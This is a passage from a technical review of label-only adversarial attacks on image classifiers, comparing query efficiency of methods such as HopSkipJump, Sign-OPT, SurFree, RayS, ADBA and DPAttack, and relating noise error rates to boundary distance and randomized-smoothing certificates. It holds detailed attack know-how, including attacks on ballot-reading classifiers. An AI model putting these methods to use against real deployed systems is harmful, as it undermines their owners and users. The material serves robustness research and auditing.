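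*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) proposes a Hessian estimate that reuses earlier queries. On four synthetic test functions, the resulting optimiser was on average 22 times as fast as a plain method without second derivatives. In attacks on a convolutional MNIST network, it needed fewer iterations to succeed than other Hessian methods. However, this comparison counts iterations rather than queries and doesn't measure the norm of the perturbations.

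### Subspaces learned from another model's gradients

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations lie in a low-dimensional space. To first order, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is a multiple of the difference between two rows of the logit Jacobian, so it lies in the Jacobian's row space. This space has at most as many dimensions as there are classes, or 1,000 for ImageNet.

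But the Jacobian changes from image to image, and a black-box attacker can't compute it. The argument shows only that each image has a small subspace containing its perturbation, but a fixed query covariance needs one subspace that works for many images. Liu and colleagues' measurements have the same limitation. They treated each Carlini–Wagner perturbation as a matrix of pixels and kept only the largest 20% of its singular values. The median length of successful perturbations rose only from 2.27 to 2.44, but the patterns they kept were different for every image.

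To find a shared space, they computed gradients of a DenseNet-121 on 9,000 images and picked out the important parts with attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. They then trained an autoencoder on the results. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The attack draws random codes, decodes them into image-sized vectors, and uses these as its random queries.

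With HopSkipJump, this shortened the median ℓ2 perturbation on every network they tested. The table shows the results with one of the four attribution methods, GradCAM:

| Data and network | Ordinary HopSkipJump | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| CUB-200 (birds), ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 |

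Each attack ran until it had nearly stopped improving. On the bird photographs, ordinary HopSkipJump thus overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of at least three, even with many queries. The subspace also transferred between very different data. Against another bird classifier, trained from scratch, autoencoders built from gradients on face photographs gave medians of 0.75 to 0.77, compared with 1.81 for ordinary HopSkipJump.

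A linear subspace fitted to the same gradients did much worse. Using the 9,024 leading principal components was about as bad as using no subspace at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradients' nonlinear structure, but there may be a simpler reason. If each gradient counted as one vector, 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so the analysis would have discarded nothing. For 224 × 224 images and 1,000 queries, a subspace of this size breaks even at a share of 0.25, which is also about what chance would give. This result would therefore be expected if the DenseNet's gradients together covered no more of the target's normals than random vectors do.

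### Sampling in an autoencoder's latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack that uses an autoencoder trained on images instead of gradients. It encodes the original image x as a code z₀, adds Gaussian noise to the code at the boundary, and decodes the result. Rebuilt images are blurry, so the attack doesn't query them directly. For a code z it queries

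x + G(z) − G(z₀)

where G is the decoder. The blur largely cancels in the difference. For small noise, the query covariance in pixel space is proportional to J_G J_Gᵀ, where J_G is the decoder's Jacobian, so the method assumes that the normal consists of changes that the decoder can easily produce. It then searches along a semicircle as CGBA does, but between codes.

The paper proves that the differences G(z) − G(z′) over all pairs of codes of length k form a set of at most 2k dimensions, and presents this as a doubling of the search space. But in an attack on one image, z₀ is fixed, so the available perturbations have at most k dimensions.

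The median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on ImageNet show a strong start and then a slowdown:

| Network | Queries | HopSkipJump | CGBA, low-frequency | Latent Geometric Chords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 23.87 | 19.86 | 4.54 |
| ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 3.41 | 5.32 | 1.77 |
| VGG-16 | 1,000 | 7.86 | 9.02 | 9.13 |
| VGG-16 | 10,000 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 2.46 |
| Vision transformer | 1,000 | 24.26 | 10.10 | 8.85 |
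| Vision transformer | 10,000 | 3.75 | 1.40 | 2.88 |

On the vision transformer, the latent attack finds a smaller perturbation than CGBA at 1,000 queries, but one twice as large as CGBA's at 10,000. A biased covariance should behave this way, because more queries reduce the noise but not the bias. The attack also minimises the distance between latent codes, and the closest code does not necessarily give the smallest change in pixels.

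The latent attack's large lead over CGBA on ResNet-50 is less convincing. CGBA's median of 5.32 at 10,000 queries is about six times the 0.88 that Reza and colleagues measured for their own attack on a ResNet-50. That 0.88 is half of what the latent attack achieved. Different images and weights could explain part of the gap, but CGBA may also have been run with unsuitable settings.

### Adversarially trained models

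If adversarial training makes boundary normals smoother, structured sampling should help more against adversarially trained models. The latent attack's tests on an adversarially trained vision transformer are consistent with this. At 1,000 queries, the median distance was 18.00 for HopSkipJump, 4.25 for low-frequency CGBA and 2.64 for the latent attack. HopSkipJump's median was 4.2 times CGBA's at 1,000 queries and 6.5 times at 10,000, compared with 2.4 and 2.7 times on the ordinary transformer. CGBA also searches differently from HopSkipJump, so smoother normals are only one possible explanation. By 10,000 queries, CGBA had again overtaken the latent attack, with a median of 1.34 against 1.66.

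Liu and colleagues applied their learned subspace to a bird classifier trained with TRADES. The median perturbation fell from 2.95 to 0.88, almost the same improvement as on the undefended network. The final distance was also close to the undefended network's 0.82, so the training seems to have added little robustness, and the test provides little evidence about robust networks. On two ImageNet networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, the learned subspace lowered accuracy at a budget of 4/255 from 58% to 47% on one and from 76% to 59% on the other.

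All these comparisons are indirect evidence of the normal's position, because the length of the perturbations also depends on the search method, the budget and the boundary's curvature. For a model with public weights, a researcher could compute the exact normal at many boundary points and measure what share of the normal's length lies in each subspace. An auditor could then compare that share with the break-even value for the planned number of queries.

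## Searching over directions without estimating the boundary normal

HopSkipJump, GeoDA and their successors use most of their queries to estimate the boundary normal, and they can shorten the perturbation only after each estimate is finished. A black-box search can instead try new directions one at a time and keep any in which the boundary is closer.

### The distance in one direction

For a direction v of length one, let g(v) be the distance from x to the nearest point along v with a different label:

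g(v) = min { r > 0 : label(x + rv) ≠ label(x) }

The length of the minimum-norm perturbation is the smallest value of g(v), the distance to the boundary along a unit direction v, over all directions. For a flat boundary at distance D with unit normal w, g(v) = D/(v · w) if v points toward the boundary, and g(v) is infinite otherwise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a random direction that reaches the boundary typically does so at about √3,072 ≈ 55 times the minimum distance.

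Computing each value of g requires a binary search. To reach a given relative accuracy, Nelson and colleagues query the geometric mean of the two bounds instead of their midpoint. If the label is unchanged at distance 0.1 and changed at distance 10, this locates the crossing to within 1% in nine queries, while querying the midpoint can take 14.

Checking whether a new direction v′ beats the best direction v so far takes one query, at x + g(v)v′. If the label there has changed, g(v′) is at most g(v), whatever the boundary's shape. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are improvements, testing every candidate and running a ten-query search on each improvement takes 1,500 queries. Running the search on every candidate would take 10,000. An unchanged label is weaker evidence that v′ is no better, because the line along v′ may have entered and left a region of changed labels before that distance.

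### The Boundary Attack's random walk

At each step, the Boundary Attack moves its misclassified image slightly in a random direction that keeps it the same distance from the original image x. If the image is still misclassified, the attack moves it slightly toward x and checks the label again.

Brendel and colleagues adjust both step sizes as the attack runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the changed label, so the attack shortens these steps when far fewer do. It also shortens the steps toward x when too many fail, and stops when their length is close to zero.

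On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. But it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, whereas DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the probabilities so extreme that the gradients vanish. A one-step gradient attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its median perturbations were 8% longer than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52% longer for CIFAR-10.

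### Descending the distance with OPT and Sign-OPT

The distance g to the boundary usually changes smoothly with the search direction, even though the label jumps at the boundary. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) therefore minimises g with methods that need only function values. Its attack, OPT, estimates the slope of g by comparing g in two nearby directions, and each comparison requires a binary search. OPT also works on boosted decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

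*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh et al., 2019) replaces the slope with its sign, which the single-query test provides. The attack adds each of 200 random vectors separately to the current direction, tests each result, and averages the vectors after multiplying each by the sign from its test. It then moves the direction against this average and measures g again.

For a flat boundary, turning v slightly toward a perpendicular vector u changes g at a rate of −D(u · w)/(v · w)². The sign of this rate depends only on u · w, so Sign-OPT in effect estimates the component of the normal perpendicular to v. Each query provides the same kind of information as a query in HopSkipJump, and Cheng and colleagues found that the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump did slightly better early on, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a shorter perturbation.

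The table shows typical ℓ2 lengths over 100 images, which the paper calls averages in one place and medians in another:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 | ImageNet, 30,000 | ImageNet, 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3.12 | 0.78 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations with a norm of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 on ImageNet. Sign-OPT eventually found smaller perturbations on both datasets using only labels. It did worse on MNIST, where its perturbation norm was 1.09 after 14,000 queries, compared with 0.88 for Carlini–Wagner.

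Cheng and colleagues prove that after T steps with Q signs each, the expected length of g's gradient is of order √(d/T) + d/√Q. They assume that g is smooth, that its gradient is bounded and that the estimation noise is symmetric with a single peak. Running the attack longer does not shrink the second term. Unless the hidden constant is small, making this term small takes more than d² signs per step, about 9.4 million on CIFAR-10. With Q = 200, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack comes close to a point where g is flat.

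### Circles through the original image

*SurFree*, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, uses no queries to estimate slopes or normals. It draws a random direction perpendicular to the line from x to the current boundary point x_b. In the plane containing that line and the random direction, it searches the circle whose diameter is the segment from x to x_b. CGBA later searched the same kind of circle in planes that contain an estimated normal.

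If the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line, points on the circle have a changed label up to some angle ψ from the line between x and x_b, and the original label beyond it. The attack first tests up to six angles, three on each side, starting with the largest. If one of them changes the label, a binary search of up to ten queries finds ψ, and the distance to x is multiplied by cos ψ. Otherwise the attack drops the direction and draws another. It makes each new direction perpendicular to the last 100.

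On a flat boundary, searching all d − 1 perpendicular directions would lead to the exact minimum. After only k of them, the planes cover about k/d of the normal's squared length, so the distance is at best about √(d/k) times the minimum. If each direction takes ten queries, 1,000 queries on an ImageNet image reduce the distance to 39 times the minimum, whereas averaging signs with the same number of queries reduces it to 15 times the minimum.

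### Flipping signs for ℓ∞

In a linear model, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, so an attack only has to find the signs. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) therefore searches over vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. It starts with all entries at +1 and flips the signs in one half of the vector, then in the other, then in each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if it reduces g. It rejects most bad flips with a single query and measures g for the good ones by binary search.

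Flipping signs in large blocks can miss useful flips of single entries. Suppose the margin is 1 and raising four pixels by one unit each lowers it by 4, −1, 3 and −2. With all signs at +1, the margin falls by 4 per unit and g is 0.25. Flipping either half increases g. Flipping only the second sign reduces g to 0.167, and flipping the fourth as well reduces it to its minimum of 0.1. On an ImageNet image, however, testing every entry separately takes 150,528 queries.

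Chen also uses RayS to check several defences claimed to have state-of-the-art robustness. Their accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under the white-box PGD attack.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids measuring g even for good flips. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then queries both at the current best radius. If only one changes the label, it becomes the new best direction. If both do, the attack tries other radii until only one candidate changes the label. That radius is an upper bound on the minimum distance, but not an exact value of g.

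### ADBA's assumption about boundary distances

The number of queries in such a comparison depends on which radii the attack tries. Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary distance is below the chosen radius. If the two candidates' distances are independent and have the same distribution, exactly one of them is below the radius with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is largest, at ½, when the radius is the median of the distribution.

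To estimate the median, Wang and colleagues measured boundary distances during attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. They fitted the density

ρ(t) ∝ 1 / (|1.134 − t|^3.066 + 0.168)

where t is the candidate's distance divided by the current best radius, between 0 and 1. Most improvements are small, so the density is highest near t = 1 and its median is about 0.73. By this density, a first try at the midpoint would separate the candidates only 35% of the time.

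The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared the two candidates' distances with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, got a p-value below 0.000001, and concluded that the distributions were the same. A p-value that small is evidence that the distributions differ, although the difference may be slight, since the histograms look alike. Wang and colleagues also assumed independence without testing it. Independence is doubtful because the two candidates have the same signs everywhere except in two blocks.

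They also predicted an average of four queries per comparison and measured 3.4 to 3.9. This agreement doesn't confirm the assumption, because the prediction covers only the tries after both candidates have changed the label at the current radius, while the measured average also includes the many rounds that end after the first two queries.

A comparison of the attack with and without the fitted median is more informative. The table gives average queries per success, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.05 on the three ImageNet networks, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on MNIST:

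| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-32 | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 470 | 1,244 | 1,005 | 813 | 697 |
| ADBA, midpoint | 237 | 769 | 768 | 607 | 601 |
| ADBA, fitted median | 198 | 686 | 652 | 482 | 505 |

Each attack succeeded on at least 95% of the images. Using the median reduced the number of queries even on the smaller data sets, where Wang and colleagues reused the density fitted on ImageNet. If the density is wrong, the attack wastes queries but its upper bounds remain valid. These runs stopped as soon as the perturbation was within the limit, so they don't show how much shorter it could have become.

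### A starting direction from the image itself

RayS and ADBA start from the same all-positive direction for every image. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed DPAttack, which chooses the starting signs from the image's frequencies. It divides the image into small blocks, splits each block into wave patterns, and measures how much each pattern's strength varies from block to block. It then adds random noise with the same variances and takes the signs of the resulting pixel changes.

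Constructing this direction takes no queries. On a ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.34 for both Gaussian noise and ADBA's starting direction.

DPAttack then flips signs in pairs of groups, much as ADBA does, but never splits a run of equal signs in the starting direction. With 8 × 8 blocks, the starting direction for an ImageNet image has about 11,000 such runs, compared with 150,528 entries.

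Liu and colleagues prove that, after any number of queries, the expected share of signs that match the gradient's is at least as high with DPAttack as with RayS's fixed blocks. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent patches and that the starting direction matches them better than chance. They also prove that, to find all the signs, fixed blocks need at least on the order of log₂(d/patch size) steps for each patch, while DPAttack needs at most on the order of the number of runs that overlap the patch.

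The measurements fit these assumptions poorly. Among the largest 2% of gradient entries, which matter most, patches were only about one entry long in convolutional networks. A patch of one entry always overlaps exactly one run, so Liu and colleagues' finding that each patch overlapped about one run is little evidence for the theorem, though they took it as support. The average run is about 14 entries long, and the search flips all the signs in a run together, so it can't correct them individually. The theorems also concern agreement with the gradient's signs, and none bounds how far the final perturbation is from the minimum.

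Liu and colleagues attacked 200 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. HopSkipJump and TtBA estimate normals, and the other three attacks search over signs:

| Maximum queries | HopSkipJump | TtBA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 19.0% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
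| 1,000 | 20.5% | 32.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's lead was largest at 50 queries, when its better starting direction mattered most. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the lead was small at 1,000 queries, with success rates of 48.5% for DPAttack, 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS.

### Small and large query budgets

The table overstates the advantage of searching over signs. HopSkipJump's success rate stays near 20% from 500 to 5,000 queries. In its original tests on a ResNet-50, however, the median ℓ∞ distance was already close to the 0.05 limit at 1,000 queries and kept falling, so Liu and colleagues probably ran it with unsuitable settings. Wang and colleagues may have done the same, since they report a success rate of only 12.7% for HopSkipJump with up to 10,000 queries.

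Maho and colleagues provide a fairer comparison for ℓ2, because they started every attack from the same misclassified image. They attacked 350 ImageNet images on a ResNet-18:

| Attack | Within distance 10 after 500 queries | After 2,000 | Mean distance after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 44% | 73% | 2.72 |
| QEBA | 32% | 69% | 2.09 |
| GeoDA | 25% | 70% | 4.63 |
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 40% | 3.48 |

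SurFree's mean distance falls fastest over the first 750 queries, and QEBA overtakes it at around 3,750 queries. The curves for the attacks that estimate normals have long flat stretches, where the attacks collect labels without moving.

In the flat-boundary calculation above, averaging signs beats SurFree even with few queries, so SurFree's early lead must have other causes. One is its random directions, which it builds from wave patterns in 8 × 8 blocks and scales to the image's content. With these patterns, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 10.2, compared with 17.2 for random pixel changes. When Maho and colleagues used whole-image wave patterns, as QEBA and GeoDA do, SurFree led only until about 800 queries.

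Label-only searches can also match attacks that use probabilities. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is filled. With an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, RayS reduced one transformer's accuracy to 49.8%, and Square Attack, which uses probabilities, reduced it to 50.0%.

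### Why a search can stop too early

An attack that accepts only shorter perturbations can get stuck at a boundary that isn't the nearest. Suppose one rival class has a flat boundary at distance 1 and another has one at distance 1.5 in a perpendicular direction. If the attack has reached the closest point on the second boundary, turning gradually toward the first raises the boundary distance g from 1.5 to 1.80 before it starts to fall. The attack has to turn by at least 42 degrees at once to find a shorter perturbation. SurFree's largest turn is initially 30 degrees, so the attack would stay at 1.5, which is 50% longer than the minimum.

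Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image and got two different perturbations of similar length. Attacks that estimate normals can also give different results on different runs, and Maho and colleagues found that QEBA's result often keeps the label of its random starting image. For one photograph of a chickadee, QEBA's perturbed image was still classified as "stingray" after 1,000 queries, with a perturbation of length 20.8, while SurFree had found one of length 0.9. For a photograph of a king penguin, QEBA's perturbation was shorter, at 2.6 against SurFree's 5.4.

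RayS stops improving when no single block flip shortens the perturbation, even if flipping two blocks together would. Restarting from other directions can find a shorter perturbation, but ADBA makes no random choices, so it returns the same result unless the user changes its starting direction.

### How many queries are needed in theory

Nelson and colleagues avoid local minima by assuming that one of the two class regions is convex. Whichever region is convex, their algorithms need only polynomially many queries for the ℓ1 norm. They don't reconstruct the boundary, which can take exponentially many queries.

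If the original class is the convex one, the ℓ1 result follows from the shape of the ball. An ℓ1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners. If every corner keeps the original label, the ball's radius is a lower bound on the minimum distance; if any corner doesn't, the radius is an upper bound. Narrowing a hundredfold range to within 1% requires testing nine radii, or at most 55,296 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ2 ball has no corners, and enclosing it in the convex hull of queried points takes exponentially many points, which is why the ℓ2 guarantee requires so many queries.

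*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves lower bounds on the number of queries needed for a different task. The attacker knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm but not the training set, and has unlimited computing power. After q label queries, the attacker must choose one rule for perturbing every possible input, and that rule must cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack.

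With two classes, q answers can lead to at most 2^q different rules. If every fixed rule works against only a small share s of the classifiers that training might produce, an attacker needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries to succeed with probability 1 − κ. For s = 1 in a million and κ = 0.01, that is 20 queries.

The lower bound on the number of queries is high when the boundary depends on many unpredictable details of the training data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on two parallel line segments, Głuch and Urbanke show that the required number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of training points, because labels in one place give little information about the boundary elsewhere. For quadratic neural networks that separate two concentric spheres, the required number grows at least in proportion to the dimension. These bounds don't apply to an attack on a single image,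 which can concentrate all its queries around that image.

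## Inferring the distance from error rates under random noise

The label-only methods described so far all begin by finding a point with a different label. Another approach is to add Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and count how many change class. If the decision boundary is flat, the fraction that change determines the ℓ2 distance to it for a known noise level. The same counts can give a guaranteed radius for a smoothed version of the classifier, but not for the classifier itself.

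### From an error rate to a distance

Let ε be a noise vector whose entries are independent normal values with standard deviation σ, so that the query covariance is σ²I. Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance D from x, with unit normal w pointing away from x. The copy x + ε changes class when w · ε exceeds D. Since w has length one, w · ε is itself normal with standard deviation σ. The share μ of copies that change class, and the distance it implies, are therefore

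μ = Φ(−D/σ) and D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t. This is the half-space estimate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through a linear model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The number of dimensions doesn't enter the formula, but it does determine how far away the noisy copies are. A typical copy lies σ√d from x, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.5 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is then more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

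If the boundary isn't flat, the direction of the error is predictable in two cases. When the region with the original label is convex, every point beyond the plane that touches it at the nearest boundary point has a changed label. At least a share Φ(−D/σ) of the copies then change class, so the estimate never exceeds the true distance. When the region of changed labels is convex, it lies entirely beyond the plane that touches it at the nearest boundary point, so at most that share change class and the estimate is never less than the true distance.

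In a linear model with many classes, the original region is convex. Suppose nine rival classes each have a boundary 2.33σ away, in perpendicular directions. Together, 8.6% of the noisy copies fall in these classes, so the formula gives a distance of 1.36σ instead of 2.33σ. Applying the formula to each rival's share separately and keeping the smallest distance removes nearly all of this error.

### The √d ratio between random and worst-case perturbations

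Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that the distance to the boundary along a random direction is of order √d times the minimum distance, both for linear classifiers and for others whose boundaries curve little enough. The ratio in Ford and colleagues' example also scales as √d. At an error rate of μ, a typical noisy copy is √d/|Φ⁻¹(μ)| times as far from the original image as the boundary is, or 55.4/2.33 ≈ 24 times for a CIFAR-10 image at an error rate of 1%.

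A single random direction gives a poor estimate of the minimum distance. For a linear classifier with the parameter δ set to 0.05, the bounds on the distance to the decision boundary along such a direction run from 0.31√d to 33√d times the minimum. The ratio varies much less for the smallest perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, which is about √(d/m) times the true minimum.

To test this, Fawzi and colleagues measured both perturbations with a gradient-based method similar to DeepFool, on 1,000 images for each of four networks. They divided the observed ratio by √(d/m), so a perfect prediction would give 1. For subspaces with a hundredth of the input's dimensions, this quotient averaged 1.05 on MNIST, 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 for both ImageNet networks. The standard deviation was 0.34 on MNIST, where such a subspace has only about eight dimensions, and at most 0.08 on ImageNet.

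An outsider could therefore run a label-only search in a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions and divide the resulting length by ten. This gives an estimate of the minimum norm but not an upper bound, because the outsider has not found an adversarial perturbation of that length. The estimate's accuracy also depends on how close the search comes to the shortest adversarial perturbation in the subspace. Fawzi and colleagues used the same method for both lengths, so a tendency to overshoot could cancel out of their ratios, but it would inflate this estimate.

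### What the estimate assumes about the noise covariance

If the noise has a general covariance Σ, the variance of w · ε is wᵀΣw, and the distance becomes

D = −Φ⁻¹(μ) √(wᵀΣw)

The distance this formula gives depends on the unknown normal w. Suppose the noise on two features has variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and 1% of the copies change class. The distance is 0.47 if the normal points along the first feature, 0.23 if it points along the second, and 0.34 if w = (0.6, 0.8). With isotropic noise, wᵀΣw equals σ² for every unit vector w, so the outsider doesn't need to know the normal.

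Low-frequency noise, which helps when estimating the normal, therefore biases the distance estimate. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ along each low-frequency pattern and is zero along all others, and the part of the normal inside that low-frequency subspace has length 0.6. The standard deviation of w · ε is then 0.6σ, and the isotropic formula gives 1.67 times the true distance.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a version of this relation, up to constants, for boundaries that are nearly flat near the input. They also point out that the shape of Σ matters little if the normal w is "typical", meaning spread evenly over the directions of the noise, because wᵀΣw is then about tr(Σ)/d, which depends on Σ only through the total variance.

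Franceschi and colleagues tested this on 30,000 ImageNet images with a VGG-19 network, adding noise only to nearly white pixels. For a typical normal, the noise needed to change 15% of the labels should be between ½√d and 2√d times the minimum distance. Most images roughly fitted this range, but those with many white pixels could exceed it. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their relation to the normal isn't random. For images above the range, an outsider who assumed a typical normal would overestimate the distance by a factor of more than two.

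Uploading the copies as image files can make isotropic noise anisotropic. A black pixel can't get darker, so clipping removes half of its noise, which cuts the variance to about 34% of σ² and brightens the pixel by 0.4σ on average. JPEG compression can matter even more. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception-v3 network that had been trained on noisy images. On ImageNet photographs with strong Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory and 10% accurate on a published set of such images stored as JPEG files. An error rate measured through JPEG uploads may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate under Gaussian noise.

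### How many noisy copies are needed

If k of n copies change class, the outsider estimates μ as k/n, with a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). Dividing this by the normal density at Φ⁻¹(μ) and multiplying by σ gives the standard error of the distance. The table expresses it as a percentage of the distance:

| Share that changes class | Distance to a flat boundary | Typical copy's distance relative to the boundary's, CIFAR-10 | Error with 1,000 copies | Error with 100,000 copies |
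|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.55σ | 36 times | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 times | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 times | 37% chance of no changes | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 15 times | 90% chance of no changes | 2.1% |

When no copy changes class, the estimated distance is infinite, and the outsider can only put an upper limit on μ. After 1,000 copies without a change, μ is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so a flat boundary would be at least 2.75σ away.

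The relative error is smallest when about 6% of the copies change class, and an outsider can reach that share by adjusting σ. But more noise moves the copies further from x, where the boundary is less likely to resemble the part nearest x. Reducing the noise helps only slowly, because even when one copy in 10,000 changes class, a typical copy on CIFAR-10 is 15 times as far from x as the boundary is.

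With a suitable σ, 1,000 labels thus give a distance with a sampling error of about 5%, regardless of the dimension. The labels give much less information about direction. If the boundary is flat and the error rate is 1%, about 100 of 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image change class, and the average of their noise vectors has a cosine of about 0.43 with the boundary's normal. Using 10,000 queries around a point on the boundary instead gives a cosine of 0.82.

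### Tests on image networks

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used the white-box attack PGD to search for the nearest misclassified input, at distance D. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the line D = 2.33σ. However, each plotted point is a median over 50 images, which hides estimation errors on individual images, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

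Individual images fit less well. The table shows four errors that the paper reports, with the last prediction calculated here from the stated noise and error rate:

| Image and wrong class | σ | Share of noisy copies | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% as printed | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |
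| ImageNet panda, "indri" | 0.08 | not given | none | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, appendix example | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

The first row contains a mistake. A distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, while 0.21% would give 0.115. The true minimum distance could also be shorter than the 0.159 that the attack found.

The panda image shows how far off the estimate can be when based on the wrong class. The estimate for "miniature poodle" is 30% longer than the perturbation found for that class, but ten times as long as the one that changes the label to "indri". If the boundary with "indri" were flat and 0.024 away, 38% of the noisy copies would have landed beyond it. A much smaller share would mean that the "indri" region is narrow near the image, so random noise can easily miss it.

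The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, with errors further away than predicted. PGD may have missed closer errors, but a real deviation would be plausible because adversarial training targets the worst directions, while noise tests the average one. In Ford and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training increased the distance more than training on noise did, but training on noise increased the tolerable σ more. An auditor who ranks models by the half-space estimate may therefore underrate adversarially trained ones.

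On MNIST, error rates under noise can even make the more robust network look less robust. An adversarially trained network known to resist small ℓ∞ perturbations was 78.2% accurate at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The robust network seems to have learned to threshold its input, which violates the assumption that the model is nearly linear.

Noise is more useful for exposing defences that only hide the classifier's gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences of this kind, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

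### A guarantee for the noise-averaged classifier

The half-space formula also gives a bound that holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This does not bound the distance from x itself to an error, because two classifiers with the same μ could have their nearest errors at very different distances from x, such as 0.001 for one and more than 1 for the other.

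Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee at x by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class the original classifier f assigns to the largest share of noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the prediction of g can't change within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is the share of copies in the top class and p_B the share in the runner-up. With two classes this is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since p_A = 1 − μ, it is the same number as the half-space estimate.

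The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes when the input moves by δ, among all those that give the top class a share p_A at x. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, the top class still has a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A flat boundary is thus an assumption in the half-space estimate and the worst case in the certificate. If f really is linear, f and g give the same predictions and R is the exact distance for both.

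For any other f, the certificate applies only to g. A customer can build g around a commercial service by sending it noisy copies of an image and taking a vote, but anyone who sends the image directly gets f's answer, which has no guarantee.

The certificate also has to allow for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to compute a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If 1,000 of these copies change class at σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.229, slightly below the half-space estimate of 0.233. If none change class, the limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/n), so the largest radius that n = 100,000 copies can certify is 3.8σ. By this formula, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, which Cohen and colleagues round to 10⁵.

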